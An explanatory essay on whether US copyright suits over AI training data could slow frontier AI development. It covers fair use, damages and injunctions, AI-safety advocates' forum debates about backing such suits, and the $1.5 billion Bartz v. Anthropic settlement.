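# Copyright lawsuits as a way to slow frontier AI, and what AI safety advocates think of them

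## How copyright law could limit AI training

Copyright lawsuits against AI companies are civil claims in which authors, publishers, artists and record labels accuse a developer of copying their work without permission to build an AI model. By June 2025 rights holders had filed nearly 40 in the United States, according to González Salmerón's *Can Copyright Survive AI?* (2025). The journalist Chris Dorrell later put the number above 50 in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*. The plaintiffs want payment, control over their work, or both. AI-risk writers, who discuss AI publicly as a possible cause of catastrophe or human extinction, have asked whether copyright claims could also slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time.

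AI safety advocates who want a slowdown fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control such systems. Current methods shape a model's behaviour only imperfectly, and a mistake with a powerful enough system might be irreversible. More time would let safety research catch up and give governments a chance to write rules. People disagree about whether researchers and governments would use the time well.

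AI progress draws on computing power, data and better algorithms. Copyright law directly affects only data, though paying authors also leaves a developer less money for chips and researchers. Developers make models more capable through scaling, which means using more computing power and more data. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), cites Google researchers who in 2022 trained a model on more than two billion documents. Four million of these were books, which made up about a fifth of the dataset by size. The Office also says that how much data a developer needs is an open question.

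### What a developer copies

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the one that did come next more probable. It repeats this across an enormous number of passages.

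Developers copy works repeatedly when they train a model. They download the works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats, filter them into subsets and copy the finished dataset to faster storage. The training software then makes temporary copies as it presents the text in batches. The U.S. Copyright Office considers it clear that building such a dataset involves the right of reproduction, the owner's exclusive right to make copies, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute this. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo any infringement.

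It is harder to settle whether the finished model is itself a copy. González Salmerón writes that a model does not store or literally memorise the works it learned from, which must be true of most works, because the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set holds about 80,000. But the U.S. Copyright Office points to a language model that had memorised at least one per cent of a dataset of more than 200 million documents, and to an image model that produced a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training data when prompted with a woman's name. The Office reasons that if a model can reproduce a work without the user supplying the original, the work must exist in some form in the weights, and anyone who copies the weights also copies the work.

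Lawyers therefore distinguish training claims from output claims. A training claim is about the copying done to train a model, and it can succeed even if the chatbot never reproduces any of the copied text. An output claim is about what the model produces. The plaintiff must show that some of the output is substantially similar to a protected work, so a story that competes with a novel but borrows none of its protected expression does not infringe. The New York Times has evidence for an output claim in its suit against OpenAI. Dorrell reports that ChatGPT has returned some of the newspaper's articles almost word for word under specific circumstances.

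Copyright claims over training could slow AI development more than claims over outputs, because a developer can often address an output claim with a filter. In January 2025, in a suit by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to a court order that requires it to maintain safeguards against infringing outputs. Such safeguards don't change how a company built its model or how it will build the next one, while a training claim applies to both.

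### Fair use, applied to a thousand novels

The main defence to a training claim is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. A judge weighs four statutory factors:

1. Purpose and character of the use: does the copier do something new with the work, and does it do so for profit?
2. Nature of the work: creative works get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. Amount used: how much of the work did the copier take, and how important a part?
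4. Market effect: does the use harm the market for the work, or its value?

Suppose a company copies 1,000 recent novels to train a chatbot that it sells by subscription. The company has a good argument that it uses the novels for a new purpose. People read them for pleasure, whereas the company extracts patterns of language from them to build a tool that also drafts emails and computer code. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted arguments of this kind and called training "transformative", the legal term for a use with a new purpose or character, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026). The subscription fee counts against the company. Its argument would also be weaker if it trained the chatbot mainly to write novels, because its situation would then be closer to the one in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross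 Intelligence*. There, a judge rejected the defence of a start-up that had copied a legal publisher's case summaries to train a rival research tool, although he later called the question hard and let the start-up appeal immediately.

The nature of the work favours the novelists because fiction is highly creative. The amount used also favours them because the company copied whole books, though this counts for less if training requires whole books and the chatbot's safeguards stop it from showing the text to users.

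Judges disagree most about market effect. If the chatbot cannot reproduce more than snippets, nobody will use it to avoid buying the novels. The novelists could instead argue that they lost the fees they might have charged for training. Judge William Alsup rejected that argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, holding that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market for training licences, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. The U.S. Copyright Office, whose views do not bind judges, would count lost fees wherever such licences exist or are likely to exist.

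The remaining theory is dilution, which holds that large numbers of machine-written books will reduce sales of human-written ones. Judge Vince Chhabria took it seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He thought that the typical romance or spy novel could lose much of its market but that *The Catcher in the Rye* might not, so the effect might vary among the thousand novelists. Judge Alsup thought that copyright law was no more concerned with such competition than with competition from schoolchildren who had been taught to write well. Fair use is a defence, so the company bears the burden of proof, but the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* lost because they presented no evidence of dilution in their own markets.

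Courts have no formula for weighing the factors together. Here, purpose probably favours the company, while the nature of the work and the amount taken favour the novelists, and the result would depend on evidence about book sales. The source of the copies may also matter. If the company took the novels from a shadow library, a website that offers pirated books for download, the Copyright Office would consider its defence weaker. The two California judges disagreed on how much piracy should count.

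### What a court can order

If the defence fails, the novelists can claim their actual losses and the company's resulting profits. Both are hard to prove, so many plaintiffs prefer statutory damages, which US law sets for each infringed work without requiring proof of loss. *Title 17* of the U.S. Code allows a court to award between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The Code's chapter *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* allows an award as low as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect wrongdoing. Because damages are set per work, it doesn't matter how many times the company copied each novel. For 1,000 novels, the company faces at least $750,000 in the ordinary case (1,000 × $750) and at most $150 million if the infringement was wilful (1,000 × $150,000).

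The company faces those sums only if all the novelists sue. One novelist with one book can win at most $150,000, which may not cover her lawyers. A class action, one lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same claim, removes that obstacle because law firms pay the costs in advance in return for a share of the winnings. Every work in the class also adds its own damages to the total. The class in *Bartz v. Anthropic* covered 482,460 books, for which Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calculates possible damages of about $360 million to $72 billion. Only works registered with the Copyright Office qualify for statutory damages, which excludes many foreign books. Without a class, a ruling settles little beyond the dispute between the named parties, and the one in *Kadrey* affects the rights of only thirteen people.

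An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, could bar the company from training on the novels or from selling the chatbot. Judges do not grant one automatically. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, a plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction must show four things:

- she has suffered irreparable harm;
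- money would not adequately compensate her;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order;
- an order would not damage the public interest.

Novelists who already sell training licences will struggle to show that money would not compensate them, because they have already put a price on that use. A novelist who refuses every offer is better placed, but the company will answer that its users should not lose a chatbot because of one book. Judge Chhabria expected that a developer whose fair use defence fails will often pay for a licence, and that a court will force it to stop using the work only if it cannot or will not pay.

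At the end of a case, a court may also order the destruction of infringing copies under the U.S. Code, along with the "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles that could be used to reproduce them. Congress wrote that list with printing and recording in mind. An order could clearly cover a dataset of pirated novels, because the files are copies, but it is unclear whether it could cover a model. On the Copyright Office's reasoning, a model contains copies of the novels if it has memorised substantial parts of them, but not if it has learned only general patterns of prose. Even if a model qualifies, the judge does not have to order its destruction and may choose a less wasteful way to dispose of it.

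### Five routes from a lawsuit to a slowdown

A copyright suit can delay one developer without slowing frontier AI as a whole. If a company falls six months behind, its customers, staff and investors can move to a rival, and the world's best model may be released as soon as it would have been without the suit. A lawsuit can therefore slow the field only if its effects spread beyond the defendant to other developers.

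Damages or a settlement take money that a developer could have spent on its next model. To slow frontier AI, these one-off payments would have to be large relative to what the leading developers spend on computing power and can raise from investors, and several of those developers would have to pay at about the same time. Bankrupting a single company would slow frontier AI only if its rivals could not buy its hardware and hire its researchers.

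Licensing costs recur with each new model or each year of sales. They would affect the whole field only if developers treated permission to train as necessary, either because appeals courts had ruled that it was or because, as Wolters Kluwer expects of some companies, they would rather pay than risk a suit. The fees would also have to be high enough to hurt the richest companies, which is hard to achieve. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the U.S. Copyright Office that licensing would favour the largest technology companies. The Office agreed that licensing is easier for companies with more money, and noted that computing power may cost small developers more than licences do. If start-ups could not afford the fees but the leading companies could, there would be fewer developers, but frontier AI would not slow down.

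A developer could also lose data because owners refuse to license it or a court orders its deletion. That would slow frontier AI if no developer could replace what the missing works added to a model's abilities by using licensed text, older books out of copyright, synthetic data (text that other models generate) or better algorithms. The evidence on substitutes is mixed. Researchers at Cornell trained an image generator on about 70 million openly licensed pictures, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train Stable Diffusion 2, and reported comparable performance. Other researchers found that models degrade when trained repeatedly on machine-generated material. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so a developer that loses one textbook can look for the same facts in another.

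A court order against training or selling a model is the most direct way to slow AI development, but it depends on more conditions than other routes. The order would have to cover a company's newest model rather than one it had already replaced, and the company would have to be unable to retrain quickly without the disputed works. A ban on sales alone would still let the company develop models for its own use. Other leading developers, including those abroad, would need to face similar orders, but a US injunction applies only within the United States. Japan, Singapore and the European Union all have copyright exceptions that permit some copying for data analysis, though their terms vary, so developers might move their training there. The EU's AI Act limits this option somewhat by requiring companies that offer models in the EU to follow EU copyright rules wherever they trained them.

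Legal uncertainty could slow AI development before any court rules. Andreessen Horowitz warned the U.S. Copyright Office that even potential liability would kill or significantly hamper the development of AI models, though the firm invests in AI companies and was arguing for fair use, so it had an interest in making that forecast. As of January 2026, no federal appeals court had decided how fair use applies to generative AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb. This uncertainty would slow frontier AI only if investors saw copyright as a risk to every leading developer, not just those caught using pirated books, and weighed it heavily against the profits they expect. Developers would also have to depend on those investors, because a company that can pay for its next model with revenue from other products doesn't need to wait for the courts.

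## 2022 to 2024: the proposal to back copyright suits, and the first objections

People who feared an AI catastrophe debated copyright suits on two public forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote as individuals, often under pseudonyms, and disagreed from the start.

### A plan modelled on the Gawker case

In 2022, a LessWrong user asked whether people who worry about AI should push for a rule that developers must license their training data. The user reasoned that slowing progress would be worthwhile because it would buy time for safety research. Needing licences would leave developers with far less text to train on. Artists already believed that OpenAI had violated their rights by training its image generator DALL-E 2 on their pictures, but lawsuits in the United States are expensive. A donor could pay for a strong case and so raise the odds of a precedent that applied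 to other developers.

The user modelled the proposal on the investor Peter Thiel's secret funding of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against the news site Gawker. Hogan won, and the damages drove Gawker into bankruptcy in 2016. But Thiel needed to ruin only one company, while slowing the whole field required a favourable precedent, so the proposal depended much more on the law itself.

One commenter doubted that US law would help, because training was probably transformative and competition harms a work's market only if the new product substitutes for that particular work. The commenter thought advocates would do better to seek new legislation. The user who asked the question replied that a flood of pictures in an artist's style could make the style less valuable, and someone else pointed out that copyright does not protect style. Judges Chhabria and Alsup disagreed over a similar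 theory, dilution, in 2025. Another commenter noticed that OpenAI seemed to have trained GPT-3 partly on pirated books, and added that downloading a pirated book could infringe copyright whatever the developer did with it afterwards. A claim over the downloading could therefore succeed even if training was fair use.

Other replies were about side effects. One commenter worried that scarce data would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and needs less copyrighted text. The commenter thought agents trained mainly this way would be more dangerous than models that learn to predict human writing. Another expected developers to combine the two methods, which they have since done. Licensing rules could still change how much developers use each method, but developers are no longer choosing between a safe method and a dangerous one.

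Another worry was that the rule would favor giant companies, which could afford to license data or create their own, and developers in places with little respect for copyright, who could ignore it. One commenter objected to the whole approach, calling an indirect ban "evil" and telling people who wanted a ban to ask for one openly.

In a separate thread, a LessWrong user asked whether copyright suits were delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The only person who answered thought the suits were speeding it up very slightly, because they gave developers a reason to work on synthetic data. The commenter guessed, without offering a calculation, that losing part of a dataset would set training back a few hours. As evidence, the commenter cited AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly from human games, and its successor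 AlphaZero, which became stronger by playing only against itself. But Go is unusually well suited to this kind of training, because its rules determine who has won, so a program can grade its own practice. Software can check computer code and mathematical proofs in a similar way, but it can't check a biography or a legal argument as easily.

### Barnett's case against an alliance with artists

In December 2022, artists staged a mass protest against AI pictures on the portfolio website ArtStation, and some planned to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. Matthew Barnett responded to friends who wanted to join forces with the artists to slow AI in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022). He did not mind people saying that they also wanted a delay, for different reasons, but he objected to helping the artists pass their own policies in the hope that any delay was better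 than nothing.

Barnett argued that because data is only one input to AI development, a rule that restricts it leaves companies free to add computing power and improve their algorithms. They would then build whatever kind of AI those inputs favoured, and some kinds are easier than others to align with the goals people intend. He therefore wanted rules that would help safer kinds of AI advance ahead of more dangerous ones. Rules that artists want in order to protect their work and income would do this only by coincidence.

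Barnett also thought a poor rule might be hard to replace. If Congress restricted training data and people later found a much better way to regulate AI, they would first have to undo an established system, so it would be easier to choose well at the beginning.

Barnett then suggested that a data rule could make alignment harder. If Congress let companies train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain, talking to the resulting model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. Companies might also be unable to get particular kinds of data they needed for alignment. Barnett admitted that nobody could yet know which data would help, but he did not want a law with an unrelated purpose to determine by accident which data companies could use.

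Barnett gave less weight to what AI-risk writers call an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving while the law restricts data, lifting the restriction would suddenly let developers use all three together, and capabilities might jump before safety researchers could adapt. He also remarked in passing that the alliance might be "mildly dishonest".

He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away. Helping vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules might then be almost the only option left, and he called doing so "desperate, but sensible". If more time remained, he expected other chances to regulate AI openly because of the danger of extinction.

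The five years, counted from his post, end in December 2027. The exception fits lawsuits badly because they take years, and a court becomes less likely to issue a final ruling in time as the deadline gets closer. Someone who expects powerful AI soon would have to hope that investors react to the mere risk of a ruling.

### Replies to Barnett

Quintin Pope agreed with Barnett and explained how the harm he feared from restricting data could arise. He argued that language models pick up human values mainly by imitating what people write, so a model that learned from fewer people would imitate those values less reliably and miss the subtler ones. He also thought it unfair to deny many people the chance to influence the first very powerful systems.

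A commenter called Jsevillamol doubted that copyright would hinder alignment work, because the most useful data for it, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was unlikely to be public anyway. Developers can pay people to produce such ratings without copying copyrighted work. But Jsevillamol also thought strict copyright could help AI developers in the long run, because few companies bothered to assemble high-quality datasets for sale and enforceable rights would give them a reason to do so.

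Another commenter, scasper, thought Barnett was asking the wrong question. Almost any restriction makes some safety research harder, he argued, so the question should be whether it harms safety research more than risky research. He asked for a concrete scenario in which a data law would do so. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum later came close to giving one, pointing out that large AI companies were already negotiating deals with large media companies, while independent research groups such as EleutherAI depended on open datasets. That harm is real, although a non-profit research group has a better fair use argument than a company that sells a chatbot.

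Barnett's image of a model from another century also assumed a stricter law than most artists wanted. The commenter c.trout, who sympathised with the artists, had not heard them call for a complete ban on training models on copyrighted work. They wanted developers to ask permission, pay, or both, much as the music industry already expected.

Later research partly supports the worry about arbitrary restrictions. In *AI needs better data than the law allows*, Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025) found that fewer than one in 10,000 images in LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets, had a clear licence for unrestricted use. Keeping only licensed images shrank the dataset dramatically and severely biased its contents. An opt-out system, which lets creators withdraw their work, distorted it less than a rule requiring permission in advance. But Shcherbakov and colleagues measured which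 subjects the images covered, and a model trained on skewed data is not necessarily harder to align. The shortage of clear licences in this one scraped dataset also does not mean that openly licensed images are scarce elsewhere, since the Cornell researchers found about 70 million.

Vanessa Kosoy offered the most precise account of how a restriction could help or backfire. Kosoy compared the resources, meaning data and computing power, that developers would need to build very powerful AI in three ways. Invented numbers make the argument easier to follow:

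- 10 units with ideal algorithms and no attempt at alignment;
- 20 units with ideal algorithms and the extra work that alignment requires;
- 100 units by brute force with algorithms like today's, which Kosoy expected to produce unaligned AI.

A limit of 50 units would be excellent, because it would block brute force but still allow aligned AI. A limit of 15 would be terrible, because developers could build only unaligned AI. A limit of 5 would stop everyone and give more time, but if a government then raised it gradually, it would pass through the dangerous range between 10 and 20. Kosoy guessed that the three thresholds came in this order, but was unsure of both the order and the overall conclusion.

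A copyright ruling gives owners a right to refuse or to charge but sets no such limit, so the amount of data that developers can still use depends on thousands of separate deals. This makes the ruling a clumsy way to reach Kosoy's safe range. It also weakens the overhang argument, which depends on a restriction that holds firmly and then ends suddenly. A successful appeal could end the restriction suddenly, but if developers can buy licences in the meantime, they will have less unused data left when it ends.

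Lauro Langosco made a simpler case for restrictions, arguing that a strong limit on data would obviously slow AI, whereas its effects on alignment were speculative and probably smaller. Chris_Leong objected to a different part of the optimistic case. He feared that copyright would slow responsible Western projects while less responsible ones elsewhere continued.

Some of the disagreement was about what an alliance involves. Davidmanheim complained that general warnings against working with a group did not help anyone decide on a particular policy. Barnett replied that he would not fund the artists' lobbying group but was not asking people to refuse all cooperation. Davidmanheim agreed about not funding the group. The exchange left open whether to support a narrow claim in court, which Barnett had not discussed.

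### Ellen's plan to fund creatives' lawsuits

Remmelt Ellen believes that nobody could control AGI well enough to keep it safe. In September 2023, he proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that a funder help writers and artists enforce their existing rights through copyright suits. He argued that new laws might take a year or two and expected industry lobbyists to weaken them, whereas a company that is sued has to defend itself in court. He hoped the copyright suits would become a template for others over working conditions, unsafe products and pollution from data centres. He thought funding the suits might also ease a long quarrel between AI safety advocates and AI ethics researchers, who focus on present harms and had less money.

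Ellen counted six class actions in the United States and none in the European Union, where he thought the case was stronger. A prediction market gave a 24 per cent chance that US copyright law would make it illegal by 2027 to train generative AI on art collected from the web. The 2019 EU directive he cited permits commercial text and data mining unless owners have reserved their rights, so he was too confident in calling it illegal there.

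A commenter defended the plan with an analogy in which an environmental group wants to stop a new coal plant because of its carbon emissions. Local residents are suing because the plant would spoil their view and lacks proper planning permission. Unlike the environmentalists, the residents would be content if the company built the plant elsewhere. The commenter argued that the environmentalists should still help, because the suit takes up the company's time and money and new sites are hard to find.

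The analogy depends mostly on the last condition. If the company could easily find another site, the environmentalists would have paid only to move the pollution. An AI developer can respond to a copyright suit by buying licences, using other data or training abroad, so the analogy holds only to the extent that those options are poor.

One critic pointed out that losing a case can leave the law worse than before. The critic thought, for example, that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had weakened later enforcement by losing suits against technology companies. Ellen agreed this was a strong point. He thought the artists who sued over Stable Diffusion had made technical mistakes, such as describing its outputs as mosaics of existing pictures, and he wanted to prepare a European case more carefully.

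The risk of a bad precedent is a better argument against weak suits than against paying for strong ones. Authors and artists were going to sue with or without help from AI safety donors. In March 2025, Remmelt Ellen shared a map of 40 US copyright suits against AI companies. A donor could have paid an economist to look for the evidence of market dilution that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. The risk of a bad precedent grows on appeal, because a federal appeals court's ruling binds every district court in its region, while a district judge's decision does not bind other judges.

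After authors sued Anthropic in 2024, a writer on the same forum urged people who wanted more lawsuits to campaign for laws that make developers disclose their training data, which the writer saw as a cheaper way to help. The authors had a stronger case than many earlier plaintiffs because Anthropic had confirmed that it trained on the Pile, a public dataset that included pirated books.

Another objection to Ellen's plan came from a commenter who feared that "nuisance lawsuits" would alienate sympathetic employees at the AI companies and persuade them that safety advocates were acting in bad faith. The commenter accepted protests and demands for a government moratorium, and might have accepted lawsuits too if they could prevent a catastrophe, but expected them to be only a minor irritation. Ellen replied that years of friendly relations had helped the companies grow and had put little pressure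 on them. The commenter conceded that advocates had relied too much on private persuasion. Neither offered evidence of how employees would react, and employees might see a well-founded claim differently from one designed to harass.

The hardest objection to answer was that artists and AI-risk writers want different things. A commenter wrote that royalties could satisfy the artists while doing nothing to prevent extinction. The commenter liked the lawsuits but wanted new money to go towards a global moratorium, and asked whether any case would finish within six to twelve months. Ellen answered that artists wanted the right to refuse as well as payment, and that a moratorium would be slower still, since governments took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The commenter's doubts about speed were justified, as the two California judges ruled on fair use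 21 months later and their rulings could still go to appeal.

### Mowshowitz on the New York Times suit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In *AI #44*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) judged that the suit had strong legal merit and that the newspaper would probably win if the parties did not settle. He wrote that the price was what mattered about the lawsuit. In the same issue he warned readers that they did not want AGI in 2024 because humanity was not ready for it, but he did not connect this warning to the lawsuit.

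Mowshowitz returned to the case at length in January 2024 and separated four complaints: that OpenAI had copied articles into its training data, that the models contained copies, that ChatGPT reproduced memorised articles, and that its browsing tool displayed articles from behind the paywall. He considered the training data the real dispute. OpenAI seemed to have largely fixed the problems with outputs, and the newspaper had obtained some of its examples by pasting in about 300 words of an old article and asking for the rest. He thought courts should ask whether people use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper.

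Mowshowitz expected that requiring developers to get permission would severely shrink datasets, raise costs and make models less capable. He treated these effects as drawbacks to weigh against creators' claim to payment, though someone who wanted a slowdown could have welcomed them. He was content for developers to use his own writing for free for the time being, though he would have liked some money for it. He also suggested that OpenAI might want to pay creators if the cost hurt its competitors more, a point similar to the 2022 worry that licensing would favour rich companies.

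Mowshowitz saw promise in wider use of compulsory licences, which let anyone use a work for a fee set by law. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI-risk writers, who wanted them for all intellectual property. Such a system would pay creators but not let them refuse, so it could slow AI only if the fees were high enough.

### Is it dishonest to back a copyright claim for safety reasons?

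The complaint about indirect bans and Barnett's remark about dishonesty are early forms of the pretext objection, the charge that someone who fears an AI catastrophe but backs a copyright claim is hiding their real reason. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the person says and believes.

The charge of dishonesty is fair if a donor claims to care about artists but doesn't. That donor is deceiving the public and perhaps the artists, who might decide differently about their case if they knew what their backer wanted. Secret funding like Thiel's may not involve a false statement, but it also keeps people from judging the backer's motives. Exposure could make people trust the backer's other warnings about AI less.

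A donor deceives nobody by saying openly that they are funding a suit because they want to slow AI and that they think the claim is sound. Barnett did not object to people who supported delay and stated their own reasons. Ellen was open about his motives in his proposal, publishing both his hope of restricting AI and his concern for artists, though he left out project details.

Honesty does not answer every version of the objection. In a LessWrong discussion of the New York Times suit, one user compared a copyright restriction meant to slow AI with a ban on electric cars meant to make Elon Musk poorer. The ban might achieve its purpose, but it would be an improper way to pursue it. This comparison works well against lobbying for a new law, which would bind everyone and so needs its own justification, but less well against a lawsuit under existing law. If a company has infringed an author's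 copyright, the donor's motives do not make the copying lawful, and if it has not, the author should lose. The objection is stronger when the donor pays for a claim they think is bad in order to waste the company's time.

Some people hold both concerns sincerely. Another participant in that discussion wanted a law requiring consent for training because it would share AI's profits with the people whose work made it possible and might leave more time for safety research. The person who started the discussion also wanted such a law, but volunteered that fear of human extinction might be biasing that view.

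Even supporters who sincerely want both to help authors and to slow AI may find that these aims conflict when a company offers to settle. A settlement that pays authors for permission to train on their books could be good for them but do nothing to slow AI. Under American rules of legal ethics, the client decides whether to accept, even if someone else is paying the lawyer. A donor who funds a suit to stop a company from training on books may therefore end up helping it to buy a licence.

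## 2025: what piracy and licensing turned out to cost

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to end *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the first very large settlement between authors and an AI company. It was the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. The money compensated authors and publishers for books that Anthropic had pirated, and the settlement did not include a licence. The judge had ruled that the company needed no permission to train on books it had bought.

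### Judge Alsup separates training from piracy

Anthropic set out to collect "all the books in the world", and in 2021 and 2022 its staff downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, including Library Genesis. The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later grew less keen on pirated books for legal reasons, and in 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

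Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Alsup ruled separately on each of Anthropic's uses of the books. He held that training was fair use, partly because the authors did not allege that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had shown users an infringing copy. He held that scanning the bought books was also fair use, since each digital file replaced a paper copy and stayed inside the company. He ruled that keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept copies even after deciding never to train on them, so he concluded that it had built a general library without paying for it. He added that buying a book later would not undo the liability for pirating it, though it might reduce the damages.

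The ruling also weakened the case for destroying models. Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word. He still ruled for Anthropic on training, reasoning that any copies inside a model served the same transformative purpose. On that view, proving memorisation is not enough to prove infringement, at least where filters keep the text from users.

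### Warnings of ruin

In July 2025 Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of nearly every US book author whose work Anthropic had pirated. This was the first class action of its kind over generative AI, and it multiplied the possible damages. Anthropic asked him to pause the case, citing "potentially business-threatening" damages, and told a federal appeals court that the class put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). The Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association supported the appeal and warned of harm to the whole AI industry.

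Anthropic had a reason to sound alarmed when it asked the court to pause the case. A company seeking a pause usually has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, as James Ball noted in Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential*. Alsup refused, writing that if Anthropic lost big, it would be because "what it did wrong was also big".

A huge verdict could still have hurt Anthropic before a higher court had a chance to reduce it. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, pointed out that a company that loses at trial normally has to post a bond for the full damages if it wants to delay payment while it appeals. Lee also had Claude simulate the case thousands of times, which gave a 59 per cent chance of damages above $10 billion. That figure deserves little weight because it depended on a chatbot's guesses about how a jury would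 behave in a case without close precedents.

### What Anthropic paid for

The two sides settled in August 2025, before the appeals court had decided whether to review the class certification. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion plus interest in four instalments and destroy its pirated copies of the class's books. In return, the owners of 482,460 listed works give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of those works, including for training. They keep any claims over what Anthropic's models produce, and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025.

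Several class members wanted more, including one who asked for the deletion of Anthropic's models and another who asked for an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín refused because these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Anthropic had stated that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on the two pirated collections in the case, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. If that is true, it could destroy the files without retraining or withdrawing any products.

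The appeals since then have not threatened the deal. The class lawyers' *Status Report* (2026) of 2 September says that no class member appealed in time, though one objector posted a request to appeal after the deadline. Two groups of law firms did appeal in time, but only over their exclusion from the $101.6 million that the judge awarded in legal fees. Both sides agree that the settlement has taken effect. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

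The parties settled before any appeals court ruled on training, piracy or the class, so the case set no binding precedent. Alsup's ruling is still the most favourable one a developer could cite for training on lawfully bought books. Anthropic still maintains that training AI on books is fair use, as its deputy general counsel told NPR.

### The damages, worked through

Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,460 works gives about $3,109 per work. The table compares this with the range of statutory damages and the price of a new hardback, assumed to be $30.

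| | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| New hardback | $30 | $14 million |
| Statutory minimum in the ordinary case | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Statutory maximum if not wilful | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Statutory maximum if wilful | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Per book, Anthropic paid about four times the statutory minimum, 2 per cent of the maximum, and 100 times the price of a new copy. This gives AI companies a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them, but no reason to train on fewer books.

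Authors receive less than $3,109 per work. After fees and expenses but before interest, about $1.38 billion remains for the 449,731 works that owners claimed, or roughly $3,060 each. An author whose publisher still holds the rights usually gets half of that. Charles Graeber, one of the three original plaintiffs, said he had turned down so much work during the case that he was "much poorer for this settlement", according to NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*.

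The class was also far smaller than the pirated library. It included only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time. The settlement comes to about $214 for each of the seven million pirated copies, some of which were duplicates.

The $1.5 billion settlement was large for Anthropic in the summer of 2025, equal to half of what the company expected to lose that year and about 9 per cent of all the money it had raised, some of which had come as cloud computing credits. But in September 2025, the month the size of the settlement became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement equalled 12 per cent of the new money and less than 1 per cent of the valuation. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion more at a valuation of $380 billion, and the settlement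 was 5 per cent of that round and 0.4 per cent of that valuation.

The payment schedule also helped. Anthropic paid $300 million after the preliminary approval in 2025 and $750 million in the summer of 2026, and it owes the last $450 million by September 2027. It had raised $43 billion before most of the settlement was due. The settlement may have delayed some spending on chips or staff, but investors replaced the money many times over. They evidently did not see the settlement as a sign of much larger losses to come.

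### The penalty falls on a lab that some saw as careful

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes about the race to build advanced AI, drew attention to the case in July 2025 with Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit*. The phrase “business-ending” came from Lee. Lovely estimated that Anthropic would owe $1.5 billion if the class covered two million books and the jury awarded the minimum of $750 for each. This matched the actual total by coincidence, because the class was a quarter of that size and the payment per book was four times as large. He also wrote that judges often cut huge awards and that a penalty large enough to put the company out of business was unlikely.

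Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the headline of Obsolete's article exaggerated the risk. One cited a small prediction market that put the chance of a court ordering Anthropic to pay $1 billion or more at 22 per cent, and added that even this would not come close to bankrupting the company. A member of the forecasting group Sentinel cited another market that put the chance of bankruptcy at 3 per cent, and thought the true figure was lower. Another reader defended the headline because juries are hard to predict when the law allows such a wide range of damages. Anthropic survived, as the doubters expected, but it paid more than $1 billion, which traders in the first market had considered unlikely.

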